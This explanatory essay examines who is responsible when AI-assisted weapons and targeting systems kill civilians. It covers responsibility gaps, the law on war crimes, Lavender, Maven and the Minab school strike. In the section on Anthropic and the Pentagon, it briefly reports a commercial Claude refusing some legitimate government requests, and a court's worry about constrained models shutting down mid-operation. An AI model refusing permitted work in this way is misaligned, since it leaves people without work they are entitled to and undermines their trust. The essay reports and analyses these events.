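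The responsibility gap remains even if the software was fixed and the army had tested it thoroughly. A soldier who knowingly attacked a marked ambulance because it had stopped beside a wreck would be guilty of a crime, but when an autonomous weapon attacks one for that reason, nobody is to blame. Himmelreich could reply that the commander is still responsible, since everyone knows that weapons can go wrong. But that is true of every weapon, and Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome must be before the commander is no longer responsible for it.

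Not everyone would call even this a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harms caused by autonomous machines are either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them the question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp goes further, calling the present concept defective and proposing to replace it with two more precise ones. These are "epistemic responsibility gaps", which are problems of knowledge, and "control misalignments", which are problems of control. In the case with fixed software, the paramedic's death looks like a problem of knowledge, because the commander could have kept the weapon on the ground but had no particular reason to.

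The remaining responsibility gap is too narrow to support Sparrow's conclusion. His first premise rules out a weapon only if, typically, nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes. If fixed, well-tested weapons attacked ambulances once in a decade, the deaths would be rare accidents of the kind Sparrow tolerates with other weapons. If they did so every month, the army would soon know, and the next commander to launch one would be taking a known risk.

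## How responsibility is divided among operators, commanders, developers and states

Sparrow considers the programmers, the commander and the machine separately and excuses each in turn. Wrongful strikes can also happen in a more ordinary way, when many people each contribute a little. Suppose an army uses software that searches drone video and phone data for workshops where the enemy makes rockets. The software wrongly flags a bakery, where vans unload sacks at three in the morning and the ovens give off a lot of heat. An operator approves the target, an aircraft bombs it, and nine people die.

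Investigators learn that the company trained the software mostly on footage of farmland. Its engineers knew that in cities about one in five of the buildings the software flagged as workshops were something else, and they put this figure in a technical report to the defence ministry. A ministry official read the report, bought the software and never passed the figure on to the units that would use it. The commander expected each operator to decide on 80 targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes. The operator saw an outline of the building and a confidence score of 91 percent, but had no access to the daytime video, which would have shown people queuing for bread.

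When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before machine learning. AI makes it worse by involving more people and making it harder for any of them to predict or explain the result.

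How much blame each person deserves for the nine deaths depends on what they knew and what they could have changed, not on how many people were involved. If two people push a car over a cliff, knowing that someone is inside, each is fully responsible, even though neither could have moved it alone. A third person pushing would not make either of them less responsible.

Responsibility that several individuals bear in this way is shared. Collective responsibility belongs to the group itself, such as an army or a company. The philosopher Philip Pettit defended it in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), partly because a group can reach decisions that most of its members reject. For example, three officers might review a target under a procedure that takes a majority vote on each legal question:

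| | Is it a military objective? | Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | Should the attack go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The procedure approves the attack because a majority of the three officers answers yes to each legal question, even though two of them oppose the attack. The army is responsible for using such a procedure, but that does not excuse the officers, who could have objected to it, or whoever designed it. Because an army cannot feel guilt or go to prison, collective responsibility mostly means paying compensation, apologising and changing the procedure.

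### Supervisors and the chain of command

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that today's automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but exercise it in collaboration with people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. Ethicists are therefore wrong, in Nyholm's view, to picture these machines as acting on their own. Nyholm compares the collaboration to a father robbing banks with his children. Even if the children do most of the work, the father is responsible because he started the robbery and is in charge of it. This view leaves much less room for a responsibility gap.

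Nyholm suggests finding the responsible person by asking who can start or stop the machine, who is monitoring it, whose preferences it follows, and who understands at least roughly how it works. All four answers may be the same for a patrol robot with one officer in charge, but they differ in the bakery case, where the operator monitored the software's output, the commander could have stopped using it, and only the engineers understood where it failed. Critics have objected that the people behind a machine often don't obviously collaborate. The engineers and the operator never met and had no common plan, so it is hard to call them a team with a supervisor.

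Other critics doubt that a robot has the capacities needed to collaborate with anyone, and would treat it as a tool. This makes little practical difference to who is blamed, since under both views blame falls on the people using the machine.

Armies already divide responsibility among people at different levels, and each superior restricts what subordinates may decide. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke argues that if an autonomous weapon operates inside this hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can each be responsible for their part in what it does.

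Spreading responsibility along the chain of command fits the bakery case better than searching for one supervisor, because it includes the ministry official and the commander who set the pace. But a chain of command is designed mainly to pass on orders. The most important fact in the case, the one-in-five error rate, came from engineers outside the hierarchy and got no further than the ministry. Sharing responsibility this way is fair only if the people in the chain also receive the information they need.

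Nyholm has since considered people who could not have known enough to deserve blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that those involved with opaque medical software voluntarily share responsibility for its mistakes. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, except that several people accept responsibility instead of one. The arrangement would work better for a hospital that wants to keep its patients' trust than for an army bombing people who never agreed to it.

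### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and different people may bear each kind. Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, and depends on what someone intended, knew or controlled. Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to others. Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a body, such as a parliament, that can question and judge them and may impose consequences. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote a society's shared goals.

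There can be a gap in any one of the four kinds of responsibility without a gap in the others. The operator in the bakery case may not deserve blame but still owes the families an explanation, and "the score was 91 percent" hardly counts as one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same difficulty for a doctor who relies on diagnostic software and cannot tell a patient why it reached its conclusion.

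Public accountability can fail even if engineers fully understand the software. A parliamentary committee might ask a minister why a targeting system flagged a bakery, and the company that built the system might refuse to reveal how it works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare systems in American states, where private contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes. They also describe how such systems move discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, whose work outsiders rarely see. Targeting software could similarly move decisions from intelligence officers to a company's engineers.

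Active responsibility can fail because people do not recognise a duty, like a manager who sincerely believes that preventing misuse of a product is somebody else's job. It can also fail because people know their duty but cannot fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who intend to obey the law but may use an AI weapon illegally because they have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

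This classification shows why a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A compensation fund could pay the baker's family without anyone explaining the attack. Explainable software would help the operator explain it, but would not show the commander that the quota should be lowered. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci instead propose designing the whole system of people, machines and institutions for meaningful human control, in the sense of tracking and tracing, though they only sketch how.

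They also criticise Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges. Engineers know what reasonable care requires for a bridge, but it is disputed whether anyone can set such a standard for AI when several companies and users shape its behaviour. The objection is fair where nobody could have foreseen the fault. In the bakery case, however, the engineers had measured the error rate, and reasonable care required little more than telling the people who would use the software about it.

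### The moral crumple zone

The operator is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the approval log. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

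Elish drew the idea from the history of accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and many accounts emphasised their error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but engineers and managers had put them in a position where such mistakes were likely.

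Experiments give this worry some support. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation. Human and machine also both erred in the bakery case, where the software flagged the wrong building and the operator failed to correct it.

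People may assign blame differently for war crimes. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. This is compatible with Awad's result, because the drivers in that study made a visible error at the controls, while an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is further from the harm. The public might therefore blame a commander too little and an operator too much. No experiment has compared how people blame an operator, a commander and a company for the same strike.

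Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, asked participants about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child at risk. More than 80 percent of those willing to judge a machine morally thought it should launch the strike, and they held a human pilot to the same norm. But they blamed the two differently, apparently because they saw the pilot, more than the machine, as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

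People also distinguish between kinds of responsibility. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed human and AI decision-makers to a similar degree and expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned more forward-looking responsibility to the humans.

The participants in these experiments all read short scenarios that described who had done what. After a real strike, the public often learns only what the armed forces release, and the armed forces have an interest in presenting a system failure as one person's mistake. The experiments leave out this influence on who gets blamed, which is central to Elish's argument.

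### What a war crime requires

Criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person intended and knew, as well as the harm they caused. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Its general rule also requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, the court's appeals judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty.

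This seems to exclude recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The legal scholar Marta Bo examined the problem in a 2021 article for the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. With autonomous weapons, the typical suspect will probably be an officer who launches a weapon while aware that it may attack civilians, rather than one who wants them dead. Whether that officer has committed a war crime depends on whether recklessness is enough.

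Lawyers have respectable arguments for and against treating recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this word covers recklessness, in the case of a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo. The Rome Statute's general rule on intent applies "unless otherwise provided", which might leave room for the same reading. But the statute uses the word "intentionally", and its drafters considered a provision on recklessness and left it out. Criminal law should also give people clear warning of what it forbids, which favours the narrower interpretation.

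The two standards can give very different results. Suppose each attack by a weapon has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly hitting civilians. A commander who orders one attack runs a 1 percent risk of an error, but for a general who orders a campaign of 460 attacks, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99 percent. A prosecutor could argue that the general was virtually certain that the campaign would kill civilians by mistake. But the same reasoning would make most generals who use artillery criminals, and foreseeing occasional errors is not the same as directing an attack at civilians. Recklessness is a better test because it depends on whether the risk was justified.

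Even without AI, an unlawful strike may lead to no criminal charges if nobody intended to break the law. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military investigation found that the crew had taken off without a proper briefing, that communications equipment had failed, and that the coordinates they received had led them to an empty field. They then fired on a building that seemed to fit the description of the target. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list but did not realize in time that the crew was targeting it. The investigation concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It did not call this a war crime, a label it considered typical of intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people, but none of them faced criminal charges.

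### Commanders and states

Command responsibility looks like a way round the problem of intent. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if four conditions hold:

- They had effective command and control over those forces.
- They knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so.
- They failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them.
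- The crimes resulted from their failure to exercise proper control.

Under command responsibility, a commander can be liable for crimes they should have known about, which is much easier to prove than intent. But someone else must have committed a crime. Here nobody did, because software cannot commit a crime and the operator honestly believed that the bakery was a rocket workshop. The commander is therefore not liable under this rule. The commander could be liable if operators had approved strikes on buildings they knew to be civilian and the commander had ignored reports about it.

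Some lawyers would extend the doctrine of command responsibility by treating machines as subordinates. This would rightly give commanders a duty to supervise them, but the comparison is strained because a commander cannot punish software. An offence of negligently deploying a weapon would be more direct. National military law already punishes dereliction of duty, which may be the most realistic charge against the commander who set the quota.

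State responsibility does not generally depend on anyone having a guilty mind. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible when its organs breach its obligations, including when soldiers exceed their orders. The First Additional Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where appropriate. These rules work well when many people contributed to a breach, because nobody has to decide whether the official, the commander or the operator was the main cause.

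A wrongful death is still not automatically a breach, because the law tolerates reasonable mistakes. In the bakery case, an army that knew the software was often wrong in cities and kept this from its operators would struggle to show that it took feasible precautions. Enforcement is the harder problem, because relatives usually cannot take a foreign state to an international court themselves. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Draft clauses on accountability are under discussion in Geneva but are not yet binding.

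### Why the law rarely reaches developers

Some relatives of the people on the airliner also sued the companies that built Aegis, alleging that it was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected the claims against both the government and the companies. It reasoned that the government owes no duty of care to the people it directs force against in combat, and that allowing lawsuits against its suppliers would impose such a duty indirectly. A family that lost someone in the bakery would face the same obstacle in an American court, even if it could prove that the software was badly made.

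Developers are rarely criminally liable either. Engineers often finish their work years before the war in which an army uses it, and the Rome Statute requires someone who assists a crime to do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Selling software that might make mistakes does not meet that test. A supplier who knows about an atrocity may be liable, however. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and in effect judged each by what he knew and what he could have changed. It sentenced to death the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no influence over the supply.

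### The bakery strike, role by role

The same two questions can be asked of everyone involved in the bakery strike.

| | What they knew | What they could change | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The outline and the score | This one approval | An honest account of the decision |
| Commander | That operators had six minutes per target | The quota and access to daytime video | An explanation, and some of the blame |
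| Ministry official | That one urban workshop in five was wrong | Whether units received the figure, or the software at all | Answers to parliament, and most of the blame |
| Company | The error rate, but not the quota | The training data and the warnings on the screen | A correction, and a warning that users will see |
| State | Whatever its officials knew between them | Procurement, training and rules | An investigation, and compensation if it broke the law |

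The official deserves most of the blame because a simple calculation would have revealed the danger. An operator who approved 20 flagged workshops in a city during one shift could expect four of them not to be workshops. The official had the error rate and the authority to act on it. A war crimes court is unlikely to convict the official, who never meant any civilian to die, so the person most at fault is among the hardest to prosecute.

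Small changes to the facts would change who is to blame. If the company had hidden the error rate, it would be more at fault than the official. If the official had told the commander about the error rate and the commander had kept the quota anyway, the commander would be reckless. If the daytime video had been one click away and there had been time to watch it, the operator would be to blame. Anyone who suspected that six minutes was too short had a duty to say so, though a junior soldier may face serious consequences for doing so.

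The company met its minimum duty by reporting the figure, but it could reasonably have done more. Its technical report reached only the buyer, so it could have added an on-screen warning for the operator, who needed the information. It could also have refused to let the army use the software in cities until the training data was better.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the general-purpose language model Claude, did insist on limits of this kind, and this led to a legal battle with the American government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed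 foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, and in early March he made this official under two laws. Congress had created the power in one of them to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

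Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company based this judgement on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's military expertise. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch to another supplier. The company also said that giving up these limits would contradict its values and founding purpose.

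Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said the company's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company may refuse to work with the government but should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". It held that decisions about war belong to those most accountable to the public.

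A developer often knows best where its product fails, and an elected government has a better claim to decide how to fight. But a company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose does not take that decision away from the government, because the government can buy from someone else. According to the district court, Anthropic also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms technically, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its terms on autonomous warfare would not have prevented the bakery strike either, since an operator approved the target.

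The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but this only partly answers the concern, because a model can also refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

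On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

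Other developers accepted looser terms. Lawfare reports that xAI quickly agreed to impose no restrictions. OpenAI announced a red line against autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Hegseth can rewrite Pentagon policy, and the current directive does not require a human in or on the loop.

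## Approving targets that a machine recommends

Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare did not prevent the American armed forces from using Claude to help prepare air strikes, because a person approved the targets. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners reportedly relied on software containing Claude from the first day. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the day before. Two years earlier, Israeli intelligence officers described approving the bombing of people in Gaza after looking at a computer's recommendation for about 20 seconds. The dispute is about how much the people who ordered the strikes added to the machine's recommendation. Nobody has shown that software ordered a strike in either war.

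### From raw data to a ranked list

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. Wood and colleagues explain that the early ones followed decision trees that developers built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. In outline, a system that recommends targets works like this:

1. The software collects satellite images, drone video, phone data, intercepted messages and old target files, and links the records that seem to concern the same person or building.
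2. It reduces the records to features it can compare, such as how often a person changes phones or whether a compound has watchtowers.
3. A model trained on known examples scores each person or building by how closely it resembles them.
4. The software lists everything that scores above a threshold, in order of score or of the commander's priorities.
5. An operator opens an entry, reads a summary and approves or rejects it.

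Before the operator sees anything, people have chosen the model's training examples and set the threshold for flagging someone. These decisions affect how many civilians end up on the list. Suppose a district has 100,000 adults, 2,000 of them fighters, and the software flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. About 35 percent of the people on the list are civilians, because the district has so many more civilians than fighters. An operator can't see that proportion by opening one entry. A score of 91 means that someone closely resembles the training examples. It amounts to a 91 percent chance of being a fighter only if testers have confirmed that about 91 percent of people with that score are fighters.

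The American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes planners clicking, dragging and dropping to prepare a strike in a single program. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways to hit them, taking fuel and munitions into account. Claude scans and summarises documents for it. Albergotti compares the result to a takeaway app that recommends dishes. The comparison is useful because the approver starts from a finished proposal and has to make an effort to find out how old its evidence is.

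### Lavender and the Gospel

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures in Gaza for attack. The army has acknowledged this system, and wrote on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and gives analysts recommendations, "with the goal of a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day, of which the army attacked half.

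Most of what the public knows about Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected militants, comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war. According to them, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and in the first weeks it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there. The army answered the main allegations in a statement that the Guardian published.

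| | What the officers alleged | What the army replied |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants for attack | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack |
| Time per target | About 20 seconds, mainly to check that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Error rate | About 10 percent | No figure |
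| Permitted civilian deaths | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, more than 100 for some senior commanders | Staff assess each strike individually and do not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

The army also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a tool that does much the same. It starts with known members of a group, calculates features of the people around them and ranks the results to find other members. The officer said that the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of what the software does, but it took place before October 2023, so it can't show how long anyone spent on a target after that.

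The 10 percent figure is also less reliable than it seems. Abraham's sources said that staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found about 90 percent correct, and then received permission to use its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. That result depends on whom the checkers counted as militants. One source said that the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Lavender probably learns from known militants and a large unlabelled population, with no confirmed civilians for comparison, which makes false alarms hard to measure. Even a correct match could lead to the wrong person, because men passed their phones to relatives or strangers.

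Later reporting has strengthened the allegation about the limit on civilian deaths. In December 2024 Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times, who had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said it had followed the law. The 20-second claim has much weaker support, because the only public evidence for it is the officers' testimony.

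In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that in May an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The army disputed the figures. The database leaves out fighters the army could not name, and nobody can tell from it which deaths followed a recommendation by Lavender.

### What a review is worth

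A simple formula shows how much protection an approver provides:

**wrongful approvals = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the reviewer misses**

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations the reviewer catches | 3 | 10 |
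| Wrongful approvals | 7 | 90 |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. If one reviewer has 20 hours for either list, each entry gets 12 minutes on the short list and 72 seconds on the long one. That could explain why the reviewer catches three errors in ten on the short list and only one in ten on the long one. If the reviewer had still caught three in ten on the long list, there would have been 70 wrongful approvals, so most of the increase comes from the greater number of entries, and hurried checking adds another 20.

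A commander who watches only percentages could miss the change. If the reviewer rejects no valid targets, 7.2 percent of approvals from the short list are wrong, compared with 9.1 percent from the long list. That share is about a quarter higher, but the number of wrongful approvals is almost 13 times as high. To get back down to 7 wrongful approvals with 1,000 nominations, the reviewer would have to catch 93 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer's checks stayed as hurried, the software would have to be wrong less than 1 percent of the time to achieve the same result.

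Applying the formula to the officers' figures gives a rough idea of the scale in Gaza. If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, it marked 3,700 people by mistake. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male baker or teacher. For those men, the share of errors missed would be close to 100 percent.

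The formula counts only mistakes about the target, so it leaves out people killed beside someone the software identified correctly. At the reported limit of 15 civilians per strike, a hundred strikes on real junior fighters could kill 1,500 civilians without a single wrongful approval. Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not prevent these deaths, so a debate about error rates can miss much of the harm the officers described.

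A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first missed. If two people each miss 70 percent of errors, and miss them independently, only 49 percent get past both. But if both consult the same outdated file, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. American investigators appear to have found a failure of this kind in Iran.

### Maven and the school in Minab

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a statement that advanced AI tools can turn work that took hours, and sometimes days, "into seconds". Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of locations to the list of potential targets in the weeks before the war.

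At about 10:45 on the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian officials put the number at 175 or more.

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of the navy's base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that the school was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it had gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency had nevertheless labelled the building as a military target and passed that label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used it to create the coordinates for the strike.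 Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but nobody has established whether they did.

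Accounts of Maven's role differ. In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was probably human error and unlikely to have come from new technology. Bloomberg later spoke to people involved in the internal review, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars and now took minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically reduced the Pentagon office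 that Congress created to prevent such strikes.

These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, software turned it into a recommendation that other people trusted. The same thing can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA gave the air force the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, planners assumed that the CIA had verified it, and the bombs killed three people in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

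Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder says that Claude, as a component of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times's description fits Albergotti's account better, and the 1,000 targets were probably the output of the whole platform. A language model that only summarises files can still do harm, for example by leaving out the date of an old report, but nobody has published evidence that this happened at Minab.

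The government's positions below come from the New York Times, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg.

| Claim about Minab | Evidence | American government's position |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Documented by images, video and the UN mission; a preliminary military inquiry reportedly agreed | Trump first blamed Iran; the head of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack |
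| The target record was years out of date | Reported by several outlets, citing people familiar with the inquiry | No published finding |
| Maven recommended the school | Alleged by Bloomberg's sources | Maven does not select targets independently, and commanders decide |
| Claude selected the school | No published evidence | No published finding |
| The strike was a war crime | The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe so | Denied |

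The military inquiry could settle several of these points. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress cited by KEYT. They said Central Command had held it since. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Amnesty International has asked investigators to examine how AI may have contributed to each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. That is the right scope, because investigators who asked only who approved the strike would learn little about why the school was on the list.

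### Whether the approvers were in control

If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, the approvers fell short of every definition of meaningful human control. Article 36 says they should know why the software suggested this person, and Horowitz and Scharre say they should know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. Nobody can learn either in 20 seconds from a name and a voice. The approvers did take a positive action, as Article 36 requires, but they were otherwise much like the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

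Minab was a different kind of failure, because the approvers could have gone wrong even with plenty of time. Their information was detailed and official, but false. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept mere approval of a planned strike only because the approver confirms that nothing has changed. In Minab a great deal had changed, and the approvers either missed it or never checked.

The tracking condition helps locate each failure. At Minab, the link from beliefs to behaviour probably worked, because military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the building from the list if they had identified it as a school. The link from facts to beliefs was broken. That link was also missing for a man Lavender had marked by mistake, since nobody looked for the facts that would have cleared him. For his family, the link from beliefs to behaviour was weak by design, because officers were free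 to approve the strike even if they knew that about 15 civilians were in the house.

Tracing is less favourable to the senior officers. Whoever allowed staff to rely on Lavender's lists after the sample check knew the approximate error rate and could foresee mistaken killings, so those deaths would trace back to them even if the officer with 20 seconds to approve a target had little control. At Minab, the analyst who knew about the building in 2019 had no part in the strike, and those who approved it apparently did not know. Still, commanders could have understood that a list compiled over decades would contain old entries, and they could have required a recent image for each one.

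Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the First Additional Protocol, but both accept a legal duty to take feasible precautions, which include verifying the target. What is feasible depends on the time available. The school was a fixed building and the United States chose the day of the attack, so any shortage of time to check it came largely from the American decision to strike so many places at once. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the United States had apparently not taken all feasible precautions.

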